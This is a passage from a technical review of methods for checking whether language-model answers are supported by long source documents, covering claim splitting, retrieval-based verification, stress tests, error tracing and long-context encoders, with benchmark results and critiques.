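Any detail the splitting model leaves out goes unchecked, even if it was invented. Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often this happens in answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o to split the answers in all four methods they compared and to judge the results.

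| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the answer, but they miss 44% of what a checker should examine. Claimify misses 12%, and it discards an ambiguous sentence even when part of it is clear. Discarding the sentence is reasonable for a fact-checker meant to avoid false accusations, but a grounding checker should report it as unchecked.

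Missing context can also change a verdict. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it may look false because he opposes regulating healthcare. Metropolitansky and Larson searched Google for each claim and for a version with as much context as possible, and the verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13% of the claims, depending on the method.

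Other checks of splitting quality had better results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims by hand and found that one was wrong, 13 needed more context and three others were missing. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) found that the parts covered everything in 49 of 50 short, simple sentences. Splitting models can still introduce errors by correcting the answer without marking the change, so Oukelmoun and colleagues tell theirs to copy claims word for word.

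### Relations lost in splitting

A list of claims can be accurate and cover every detail but still lose the connections between the claims. Suppose the assistant adds this sentence to its answer about the contract: "The amendment requires written consent for subcontractors because a subcontractor caused a critical fault." A schedule does record such a fault, but according to the amendment, the parties added the requirement because of a new data-protection law.

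| Claim | What the contract contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment requires written consent for subcontractors. | The amendment says so. | Supported |
| A subcontractor caused a critical fault. | A schedule records the fault. | Supported |
| The fault was the reason for the consent requirement. | The amendment gives a different reason. | Contradicted |

If the splitting model writes only the first two claims, both pass the check even though the sentence is false. Hu and colleagues list lost causal, comparative and contrastive relations among splitting errors.

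The usual response is to keep the relation as a separate claim, as in the third row. *CLATTER* (2025), which uses one judge to both split and check the text, does this in a prompt with an example about a blue motorcycle parked by doors with chipped paint. The list of claims includes "the motorcycle is next to the doors", but it also includes "the doors are paint", which no document is likely to support. Since a sentence passes only if all its claims do, one such claim is enough to reject a true sentence.

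Another remedy is to keep details such as time, place, cause and condition attached to the fact they qualify. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds these details as separate qualifiers. A statement about France's population in 2026, excluding overseas departments, becomes one core fact with two qualifiers. The checker reads them together and marks which piece is wrong, so an answer with the wrong year still gets credit for the population figure. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for a method that uses triples without qualifiers. The improvement is small, but biographies contain few of the conditions and exceptions that are common in contracts. Contracts would also be hard to represent in this format, because a qualifier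 can modify only the core fact, which leaves no obvious place for an exception to a condition.

Both remedies can cause more false alarms. Adding claims creates more chances for one, and some judges reject valid statements when they have extra details to check. A true relation may also depend on evidence from more than one passage, for instance if the contract gave the reason for the amendment in a separate recital.

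### RT4CHART, stage by stage

In RT4CHART, the system of Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini does both the splitting and the judging by default:

1. It splits each sentence of the answer into claims without seeing the source, so that the source can't influence how it words them.
2. It compares every claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, each sharing ten sentences with the next, and labels the claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "not in context" for each chunk.
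3. A fixed rule combines the labels. A single contradiction prevails over any amount of support. Without one, a single supporting chunk is enough.
4. The model judges the claim again with the whole source in view. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk as a place to look. If none did, the model searches without a hint.
5. The answer passes only if every claim ends up as "entailed".

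In the contract example, the third step lets the amendment outweigh the old clause on subcontractors. The second reading can correct false contradictions, and the weekend claim depends entirely on it.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 examples from RAGTruth that new annotators had relabeled. The new annotators marked 865 unsupported passages, compared with 86 in the original labels. The scores are for detecting answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

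| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM, the best competitor | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o mini with one direct prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RT4CHART without the second reading | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 83% improvement over HHEM, but the direct prompt is a more informative comparison because it uses the same language model. They credit most of the gain to the claim-based checks on chunks. This is true for locating the faulty words in an answer, where the full system reached an F1 of 0.404 and the direct prompt 0.081. For the verdict on the whole answer, the second reading added 0.036, while splitting and chunking together added only 0.013, about as much as the full system's score varied over three runs (a standard deviation of 0.014).

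On RAGTruth-Enhance, a larger set of 2,675 examples that the team re-labelled, the second reading raised recall from 0.881 to 0.920 and lowered precision from 0.811 to 0.781, leaving F1 at 0.845. Changing the language model had a larger effect than either stage. With GLM-4.7 in place of GPT-4o mini, F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ and fell to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. The ablations never remove splitting while keeping the chunks, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting. The way of splitting made little difference on RAGTruth-Enhance, where F1 was 0.844 when working sentence by sentence and 0.839 when splitting the full answer at once.

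RAGTruth's sources are at most a few pages long. The contract, with perhaps 4,000 sentences, would make 266 chunks, so an answer with 20 claims would need 5,320 chunk checks and then 20 readings of the entire contract. With that many chunks, false contradictions would be common, and the second reading would have to overturn most of them. Yu and colleagues also report that the system tends to reject faithful answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself, as a contract with schedules and amendments does. The second reading is possible only if the whole source fits in the judge's context window. For a longer source, the chunk labels would be final, and the weekend claim would stay "not in context".

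## Stress tests and error tracing: retrieve-then-verify

Retrieve-then-verify is the usual alternative when a source is too long for a judge to read whole, or when reading it all for each claim costs too much. Researchers have tested this method in two ways. In a stress test, they change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the wording of a claim, and check whether the score changes. In error tracing, they take claims for which annotators have marked the evidence and follow that evidence from the search to the judge to find which step caused a wrong verdict.

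### Scoring only the most similar passages

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, set out a simple version of the method:

1. Split the summary and the source into sentences, and compute an embedding for each one.
2. For each summary sentence, find the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. Widen each of the three into a snippet by adding the sentence before it and the sentence after it.
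4. Score the summary sentence against each snippet with an existing checker, and keep the highest score.
5. Average these scores over all J summary sentences.

score = (1/J) × Σⱼ max over k = 1, 2, 3 of checker(summary sentence j, snippet k)

Apart from the search, this method uses the same maximum and mean as SummaC-ZS, so it has the same trouble with joint evidence and with single errors in long answers. For each claim about the example contract, the checker would read about nine of perhaps 4,000 sentences.

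Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore as the checker. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence, given the source text. By itself, BARTScore truncates a long article. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well each method's ranking of summaries agrees with that of human experts. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Articles and labels | BARTScore, truncated article | With the search |
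|---|---|---|
| Medical papers, LongSciVerify | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Mostly physics papers, LongSciVerify | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Medical papers, LongEval | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The large gains are on LongSciVerify, which Bishop and colleagues built, and its labels favour their method. Instead of reading the articles, the annotators judged whether each summary sentence was supported by two snippets that an embedding search had picked. If the real evidence was elsewhere in the article, they marked the sentence as unsupported, and a checker that missed the same evidence got credit for agreeing with them. The gain is only 0.07 on LongEval, where annotators considered the whole article. With 40 summaries, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.11, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

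The number of snippets made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.605 with one snippet per sentence, 0.610 with three, 0.590 with eleven, and 0.575 when every sentence of the source was checked. A slow decline is expected under the max rule, but any method also scores worse against the same labels when it finds evidence the annotators never saw. The saving in time is more certain. Checking 15 articles took 8 seconds with three snippets and 134 seconds with the full source.

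### Fitting the evidence into 512 tokens

*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial checker from Deepchecks, built around an entailment model with a 512-token limit. The checker splits the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens and discards those that a small classifier labels non-factual, such as titles and greetings. It then splits the source into chunks, sized so that several would fit in the window beside the claim, and retrieves the most relevant ones. The entailment model scores the claim against each retrieved chunk, and a final rule combines the scores, giving more weight to negative results.

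On RAGTruth, this system detected faulty answers with an F1 of 0.83, just below the 0.84 of a much larger model trained on that dataset. The published method, using openly available components, scored 0.72. The other eleven points came from a proprietary entailment model and unpublished improvements to chunking, search and context construction, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from better retrieval.

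The average also hides the system's failure on answers written from structured data. About 64% of those answers contain an error, and 64% of its flags were correct, so they were no more reliable than random flags. The system's F1 on these answers was 0.72, lower than the 0.78 from flagging every answer. Gerner and colleagues blame the difficulty of chunking formatted data and the small share of such data in their training set.

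RAGTruth is an easy test of retrieval. A 60-token claim leaves room in the window for about 450 tokens of evidence, which is at least a quarter of almost any RAGTruth source but less than 0.5% of the contract. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving so few chunks makes the system more likely to miss the right ones, especially in noisier real-world data. The model also scores the chunks separately, so it can't combine evidence from different chunks.

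### Rewording the summary

A checker that measures support should give about the same score to two summaries with the same meaning. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested this in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, using six checkers and the snippet search from LongDocFACTScore. They had GPT-4o rewrite human-written summaries in seven ways: paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening, introducing equivalent negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source. The sources were science-fiction stories averaging 6,100 tokens, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights averaging 10,800, and sets of computer science papers averaging 14,700.

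Scores changed most on the legal summaries. The table gives the mean scores on those summaries for three of the rewordings. UniEval is a checker based on question answering.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
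| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.45, AlignScore would pass the average legal summary but reject its paraphrase. MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly change except under negation, which halves them.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the negated summaries are probably false. When Mujahid and colleagues compared the rewrites with the originals, an entailment model found contradictions in 54 to 68% of the negated sentences and in at most about 5% for any other type of rewording. They point out that sentence-by-sentence comparison can misjudge a negation that preserves the meaning of the whole. But one of their published examples plainly reverses the meaning, so a checker should give it a low score. The original says certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from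 large datasets, and the rewrite says they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from small datasets".

Adding a sentence from the source isn't a pure test of stability either. The legal summaries average 4.2 sentences and have an AlignScore of 0.52. One more sentence with a perfect score would raise the average to 0.61, and the measured score was 0.58, so averaging sentence scores accounts for most of the change. The paraphrases are better evidence because almost none of them contradict the original, and they confirm that AlignScore and SummaC-Conv respond to wording in legal text.

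Even on reliable rewrites, a stable score doesn't show that a checker is accurate. A checker that accepts every summary, or rejects every one, never changes its score and so passes the test perfectly. BARTScore comes close to rejecting everything on the stories, where its mean score is between 0.02 and 0.07 for every version. A test of accuracy also needs changes that should lower the score. Lei and colleagues made such a change by deleting the evidence for supported claims.

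Mujahid and colleagues also looked at broad claims, which resemble much of the source without matching any one passage closely. They measured this as the average similarity between a claim's embedding and those of all n source sentences:

similarity of claim j = (1/n) × Σᵢ cos(claim j, source sentence i)

In the legal and story summaries, scores fell as this similarity rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. In the computer science summaries, many checkers gave broad claims higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeat the same point. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the falling scores as lower reliability, which is plausible because the evidence for a claim like "the supplier bears most of the risk" would be spread across dozens of clauses, too many to fit in three snippets. But no one labelled the claims as correct or incorrect, so scores may also have fallen because summary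 writers made more mistakes in their broad claims.

### How long the passages should be

Wider snippets helped some checkers far more than others. When Mujahid and colleagues added two sentences on each side of every retrieved sentence, AlignScore's average on the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. SummaC-ZS rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, and BARTScore from 0.15 to 0.16. AlignScore and MiniCheck were trained on longer passages and can use the additional context. BARTScore's small gain may explain why snippet width made little difference in Bishop and colleagues' tests, which used only BARTScore.

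MiniCheck's scores rose further in the rewording test, where it apparently read whole documents. The original legal summaries scored 0.84 in that test, compared with 0.53 when MiniCheck read three-sentence snippets. The story summaries scored 0.56 in the rewording test and 0.15 with snippets. People wrote these summaries, so most of the sentences are probably supported, and the lower scores with snippets suggest that the snippets often lacked the evidence. But neither comparison includes summaries known to be wrong, so scores would also rise if the checker became too lenient with more text.

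*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* has labels for both kinds of claim. It varied the chunk length from 1 to 20 sentences on claims from FEVER. Accuracy was poor below five sentences, levelled off from 13, and peaked at 94.3% with 15. Longer chunks did slightly worse. But FEVER's copy of Wikipedia averages fewer than eight sentences per page, so a chunk of 15 usually holds an entire page. The test shows that a checker does better with a whole short page than with part of one, but it doesn't show how to divide a long document such as a contract.

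With 15-sentence chunks and five passages per claim, the search found evidence for 95.6% of supported FEVER claims in a pool of 50,000 documents, and for 88.3% of supported scientific claims in a pool of 500,000 abstracts. These figures count a search as successful if it returns at least one valid passage, so they overstate success on claims that need two. The entailment model settled about 40% of the claims without the large language model. Overall accuracy on 659 FEVER claims was 94.0%, effectively tied with the 93.3% achieved when the language model judged every claim, and the combined system cost much less to run.

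### Whether the search or the judge failed

These accuracy figures combine errors from searches that missed the evidence with errors from judges that misread it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two by keeping every passage the judge received. They used 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (deliberately difficult claims about Wikipedia), and AVeriTeC (real-world claims with evidence from the web).

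Their basic system searches once, with the claim as the query. It ranks passages by shared words and again by embeddings, and gives each passage a combined score:

combined score = Σ 1 / (60 + the passage's rank in a list)

The sum covers the lists in which the passage appears. A second model re-ranks the best candidates, and a nine-billion-parameter judge model reads at most eight of them. Fixed rules then check the verdict. For example, a "supported" verdict stands only if the judge marked at least one passage as supporting the claim.

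The system first searched stores that held only the annotators' evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. Search can hardly fail in stores this small, and it delivered complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and the judge had the complete evidence for 56 of those.

The most common error, with 34 cases, was answering "not enough information" when the evidence supported or refuted the claim. In 33 of these cases the judge had the complete evidence, so more searching could not have corrected the error. The judge itself gave no verdict in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it gave a verdict that the rules overturned.

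Some of the judge's refusals reflect a strict standard of proof. It didn't accept that describing a film as science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film, and it didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. In four cases the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge replied that the passages contained no information about the event itself. A fact-checker should probably reject such a claim, but the judge's caution would often be correct for a grounding checker.

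The rules caused errors that were harder to defend. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly rejected it in its reasoning but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage, even though the judge had marked the evidence as refuting the claim. Another rule, meant for claims about who said what, mistook "states" for a verb and ran on a sentence about revenue that "goes to states". On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

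In two cases, the rules failed on joint evidence, as the max rule does. The judge read two passages together and correctly concluded that they supported the claim. It also correctly marked each as partial support, but the rule then rejected the verdict because neither passage was sufficient alone. Reading passages together is therefore not enough if a later step requires a single passage that proves the claim. The prompt in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) avoids this by requiring one verdict on all the documents combined and a separate label of full, partial or no support for each document. It also requires word-for-word quotations, which a program compares with the source. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim.

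More than one judge made these errors. When ten models received identical passages, all of them answered "not enough information" to some claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, at rates from 8 to 38%. Larger models didn't do this less often. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of these answers may have been justified.

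### Searching full collections

The same claims were much harder to check against full collections. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the collection grew to 20.8 million passages covering Wikipedia. For AVeriTeC, each claim had its own archive of web pages, averaging about 550,000 passages. The table also includes three systems that can search more than once. The "gate" prompts the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and identify what is missing. The "ledger" writes several questions in advance and follows up on any that remain open. The agent chooses what to search for and which passages to read.

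| System | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, small store | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| One search, full collection | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Gate, full collection | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Ledger, full collection | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent, full collection | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

With a single search, scores drop by 17 to 29 points, and the adaptive systems recovered at most a small part of that. The agent's six-point gain on AVeriTeC is within the margin of error, and the agent made about eleven model calls per claim instead of one. Chance variation between runs was also large. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search with almost identical inputs, it scored 66.0, 51.6 and 38.0%, matching the agent exactly on the first two datasets. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent did 1.5 points worse than the single search, with a 95% interval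 from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better. In a later run with less random variation, the gate gained between one and four points, still far less than the loss.

On Wikipedia, one search still found complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, and the system judged 101 of them correctly, the same number as with the small stores. Missed evidence therefore explains little of the drop. Almost all of it came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", of which the system got 49 right with the small stores and only 14 with full Wikipedia. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small store had contained nothing on the subject. The full collection supplied related pages, and the judge nearly always decided that they supported or refuted the claim. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the study didn't check whether the new pages settle the matter. But the pattern matches Liu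 and Zhao's finding that related passages mislead models far more than irrelevant ones.

AVeriTeC differs because its archives contained every page the annotators had cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and one search gave the judge all the cited pages for only six. The form of the evidence also changed, because the small stores held the annotators' own answers, which sometimes state the conclusion, while the full collections held raw web text. Searching therefore can't account for all of the 29-point drop.

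*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested the same question by giving a model the correct evidence directly. Accuracy rose from 38.1% with one search to 87.3% on 63 AVeriTeC claims, and from 60.0% to 70.9% on 55 claims about climate science. An agent that could request a second search reached 47.6% on AVeriTeC, six more correct verdicts than with one search, and 56.4% on the climate claims, two fewer. It requested a second search on fewer than a third of the claims. Better evidence can therefore improve accuracy a lot where search is the bottleneck, but the agent achieved only a small part of that gain.

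### How far a collection resembles one document

The example contract would split into about 2,000 two-sentence passages like those in the Wikipedia collection. That is about one ten-thousandth the size of the Wikipedia collection and forty times the size of the small stores. Its size alone should make it easier to search than Wikipedia. Some AVeriTeC claims failed for lack of a cited page, but that can't happen in a grounding check because the source is complete by definition.

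Other differences make the contract harder to search. A FEVER claim usually names a person, a film or a holiday, which leads the search to one page. In a contract, "supplier", "customer" and "notice" appear in nearly every clause, so similarity is less useful for locating the evidence. Facts on the web often appear in several places, so a search that misses one copy can find another, but a contract may state a deadline only once. Its definitions and amendments also change the meaning of clauses they don't resemble.

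The problem with related passages probably carries over most directly. A small store may contain nothing relevant to a false claim about Labor Day, but a contract will have a clause on the same subject as almost any false claim about it. A search will find that clause, and the judge has to detect that it differs slightly from the answer. High retrieval recall doesn't prevent mistakes here, because recall is measured only on claims that have evidence.

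### Agents that search a document repeatedly

Repeated search can find joint evidence that one query can't reach. For the weekend claim, a search for "critical fault" returns the clause that requires a response within four Service Hours. An agent that reads the clause can see that "Service Hours" needs a definition, search for the term, and find it defined 62,000 tokens earlier. A judge can then read both passages together. Repeated search adds the step missing from Kumar's experiments, where a useful sub-question could be written only after reading the first passage.

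Strong agents already search this way. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about a book supplied as a file. The coding agent Codex searched the text for the names in the question and read only the passages around the matches. A prepared index of the chapters didn't improve its accuracy. Searching alone worked poorly with twenty books in the folder. Codex scored 0.26 on open questions in English, compared with 0.46 when it had an index with a short description of each part. Checking an answer against a large set of contracts may require a similar index.

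Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks if they search files and regularly condense their working history instead of keeping everything in context. Their tests include questions that require reasoning across sets of reports averaging 100,000 tokens, the length of the example contract. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, which are far stronger than the nine-billion-parameter model in Pavlíček's study. With the small Wikipedia stores, about half of that smaller model's investigations ended because it repeated an action. Its failure to improve on a single search is therefore weak evidence about what a leading model could do. But checking a claim is harder to finish than answering a question, because if the claim is unsupported there may be nothing to find.

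A system can also find both passages and later drop one. In Pavlíček's study, the gate and the ledger choose the final eight passages by comparing each candidate with the original claim, so the definition of Service Hours could lose its place to a less useful passage that repeats the claim's words. The agent, which picks its own final passages, also lost evidence. It retrieved complete evidence for 98 of the 128 Wikipedia claims but passed it to the judge for only 85, while a single search did so for 109.

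One of the study's systems was designed for chains of evidence. It plans up to four dependent questions, requires a quotation for each answer, inserts the answer into the next query, and keeps the passages of a completed chain together. Even with the small stores, it scored 14 to 23 points below a single search. Much of the loss came from replies in the wrong format, because a task counted as failed if any step broke the rules, even though the judge still gave a verdict. A stronger model should make fewer such mistakes, so the result is mostly evidence against this implementation, though it also shows that each added step can introduce another failure.

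Notes can carry evidence from one step to the next. The agent in *MEMENTO* (2026) reads a book through a window of about 16,000 tokens. When the window fills, the agent starts again with only the question and its saved notes. It could record the fault clause, restart, and then look for the definition. But if its note said "four hours" instead of "four Service Hours", it would have no reason to look. For a grounding check, notes should keep the exact wording and its location, so the judge can read the source itself at the end.

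Pavlíček's agent made eight to eleven calls per claim, so checking a long answer with 20 claims this way would take roughly 150 to 220 calls, compared with about 20 at one search per claim. *EAVer* (2026) addresses this by training an agent to group related claims and reuse evidence it has already found. For the contract, one search could then serve both the payment claim and any other claim about invoices.

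Repeated search helps less with the subcontracting claim. The old clause gives the supplier the right that the claim describes, so a system that checks whether its evidence is sufficient will probably stop there. It will find the amendment only if it also looks for changes to the clause, for instance by searching for the clause number. An instruction to search for contradicting evidence before accepting any claim would help, but it would also add searches for every true claim.

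No single passage can establish the arbitration claim. An agent can search the full text for several related terms, but the judge would need the list of searches and their empty results. Under the rules in Pavlíček's study, a "supported" verdict needs a supporting passage, so the system would change a correct "supported" verdict on this claim to "not enough information" unless the judge wrongly marked some passage as support.

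## Truncated against full reading: encoders with longer windows

Retrieval gives a small checker only a few passages from the source. Some researchers have instead tried to make the checker read the whole source. An encoder with a few hundred million parameters can process a long document in milliseconds, but its designers first have to make it accept the full text and then use it. They have done this by combining chunks inside the model or by stretching its position encoding.

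### Combining chunks inside the model

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, start from RoBERTa-large, an encoder that reads at most 512 tokens, and build a larger model around it:

1. Cut the source into up to 32 chunks and the answer into up to 8, each 256 tokens long.
2. Run the encoder on every chunk separately and keep one vector for each.
3. Line up the vectors, with a separator between source and answer, and pass them through another attention layer in which each vector can draw on all the others.
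4. Take a single vector for the whole line and classify the answer as faithful or unfaithful.

Luna scores each window and applies a fixed rule to the scores, whereas this model learns how to combine its chunks. It can in principle connect a clause in one chunk with a definition in another, which the max rule can't do. It also takes less computation than full attention, since forty chunks of 256 tokens need 2.6 million token comparisons and full attention over the same text needs 105 million.

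The drawback is that the encoder reduces each source chunk to one vector before the chunk is compared with the answer. The vector for the payment clause has to preserve "45 days", but the encoder produces it without access to the answer's mention of a deadline. In chunked entailment, the model processes the clause and the claim together.

The team trained and tested on BookSum, a collection of book chapters with human-written summaries. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. GPT-4o corrupted about half of the summaries, either adding an invented sentence or rewriting an existing one to contradict the original. The table gives results on 950 test summaries. HAT and Longformer are encoders designed for long documents, which the team trained on the same data. RefChecker uses GPT-4o mini to split each summary into claims and check each one.

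| Checker | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 48.4% | 70.6% | not given | 41.0 |
| Longformer | 47.9% | 87.5% | not given | 18.2 |
| AlignScore | 50.1% | 60.0% | not given | 1.4 |
| RefChecker | 52.1% | 51.2% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini, one direct prompt | 53.1% | 78.7% | 57.4% | 0.79 |
| Combined chunks | 54.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 18.6 |

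The 67.2% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the precision and recall. Since 52% of the test summaries contain an error, flagging every summary would give a precision of 52%. With a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73.2%, the model must also have flagged about two-thirds of the error-free summaries, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54%. The figures may come from different thresholds, but a user who wanted the higher accuracy would need to know which threshold produced it.

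A model may also be able to recognise the corrupted summaries without reading the chapter. In one published example, the corrupted summary calls mercenaries essential but keeps the original's description of them as unreliable. In another, GPT-4o corrected the human writer's punctuation while adding its invented sentence, so a model could learn to associate tidy punctuation with corruption. The team's only quality check measured fluency, which improved slightly after the corruption and can't show whether the labels are right. The results don't include a control that reads only the summary, which would show how much these cues matter. But HAT and Longformer trained on the same summaries and still couldn't separate good from bad, so the cues can't be very easy to learn.

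AlignScore is the closest to a chunking baseline here, and it did no better than guessing. The comparison is unfair to chunking because the team's own model had trained on 1,000 examples of exactly these corruptions, while AlignScore had trained on none. AlignScore's averaging also puts it at a disadvantage, since each corrupted summary has only one false sentence.

The model was about twenty times faster than GPT-4o mini, but it ran on eight GPUs, while GPT-4o mini was called through a commercial service. The example contract would fill 391 chunks. One attention layer can take up to 512 chunks, but the team hasn't tested the model on anything longer than these chapters.

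### Stretching the position encoding

Liu, He and colleagues keep the whole source in one piece with a 32,000-token encoder. They built it from ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

A rotary encoding treats a token's vector as pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position increases. Attention then depends on the angle between two tokens, which is their distance multiplied by the speed. The fast pairs complete many turns within a short passage and capture local word order. The slow pairs complete less than a turn over 8,000 tokens, so greater distances produce angles the model never met in training. A method called YaRN slows these pairs down by a factor s:

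angle = distance × original speed / s

With s = 4, two tokens 32,000 positions apart get the slow-pair angle that used to belong to a distance of 8,000.

After this change the encoder needs more training, usually by masked language modelling, in which the model restores hidden words from the rest of the text. Liu, He and colleagues found that this method damages long-range attention even when the training texts are long. Most hidden words can be guessed from their neighbours, so a model that ignores distant text predicts them almost as well. Each update tunes the weights for local guesses and overwrites those that carried information over long distances. After ordinary training, the encoder could restore a word from a nearby mention, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the mention was more than 1,000 tokens away.

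Their remedy is to hide words that the neighbours don't reveal. If a text says early on that the shuttle Discovery launched the Hubble telescope on mission STS-31, the training hides "Discovery" and "STS-31" where they recur in the second half. A related mask picks a few early words as anchors and hides their later occurrences. The team also penalises changes to weights that mattered in the original model:

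loss = prediction error + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the original value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ (1,000 in this case) sets the strength of the penalty.

These measures roughly doubled the reliable distance, to about 2,000 tokens, but that is still a sixteenth of the advertised window. The masking rule may be part of the reason, because it requires a word to appear in both halves of the text but allows the two mentions to be close together on either side of the middle.

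More long-document training doesn't reliably help other encoders either. *moBERTo* (2026) describes a Portuguese version of ModernBERT trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. An extra ten billion tokens of long-context training raised its score on a document search task from 0.591 to 0.603 at 2,048 tokens, but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.588 at 4,096 and barely changed it at 8,192.

### Accepted length and effective length

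An encoder can accept more text than it uses, and the clearest example is vLLM Semantic Router's multilingual encoder, *mmBERT-32K-YaRN*. It restored a hidden word every time when the word's earlier mention was up to 2,048 tokens away, but never when the mention was 4,096 or 8,192 tokens away.

The same model card lists a perplexity of 1.00 at 32,768 tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each word, and 1 is a perfect score. No model can perfectly predict hidden words in ordinary web text, so the most likely explanation is that the test left the words visible. A builder who relied on that figure would conclude that the encoder uses its full window.

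An encoder can also fail to use evidence within its window. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, an encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya is built on the larger ModernBERT and by default drops everything beyond 512 tokens without warning, though it isn't a grounding checker. They inserted a short passage containing the answer at various points in 1,800-token documents of office boilerplate, and read each document with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The table compares the released model with two further-trained versions. Guessing would be right 27% of the time.

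| | Released | Trained on short texts | Trained on short and long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, evidence cut off | 26.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Accuracy, evidence inside the window | 38.5% | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on all documents, 512-token window | 33.1% | 36.4% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy on all documents, 2,048-token window | 39.2% | 39.8% | 70.5% |

Widening the window helped little unless the model had been trained on long texts. Given the full document, the released model was right 60% of the time when the evidence came first, but only 38% when 100 tokens of boilerplate preceded it. The version trained on long texts had a training window of 1,024 tokens. Its accuracy averaged 74% when the evidence was at positions 100 to 800 but fell to 53% at positions 1,000 and 1,500, even though no text was cut.

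Its training also helped only against some kinds of surrounding text. When Khan and T surrounded the evidence with 800 tokens of similar-looking material for other questions, both further-trained versions fell from about 95% without added text to 44%. A contract is closer to this case than to the boilerplate, since most of its clauses resemble one another.

### A test on 337 long sources

Liu, He and colleagues turned their encoder into a checker that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They trained it on 21,290 examples, mostly from RAGTruth, whose longest document has 2,632 tokens. According to llm-semantic-router's *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, the training also capped inputs at 8,192 tokens. The checker was therefore not trained to judge answers against long sources.

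To test it, the team collected stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote the answers, the team used prompts to inject errors into half of them, and software labelled the faulty passages. The 337 cases average 17,550 tokens. The team compared it with LettuceDetect, which reads up to 8,192 tokens.

| | 32,000-token checker | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|
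| Sources truncated | 0 | 320 |
| Recall of unsupported text | 0.547 | 0.056 |
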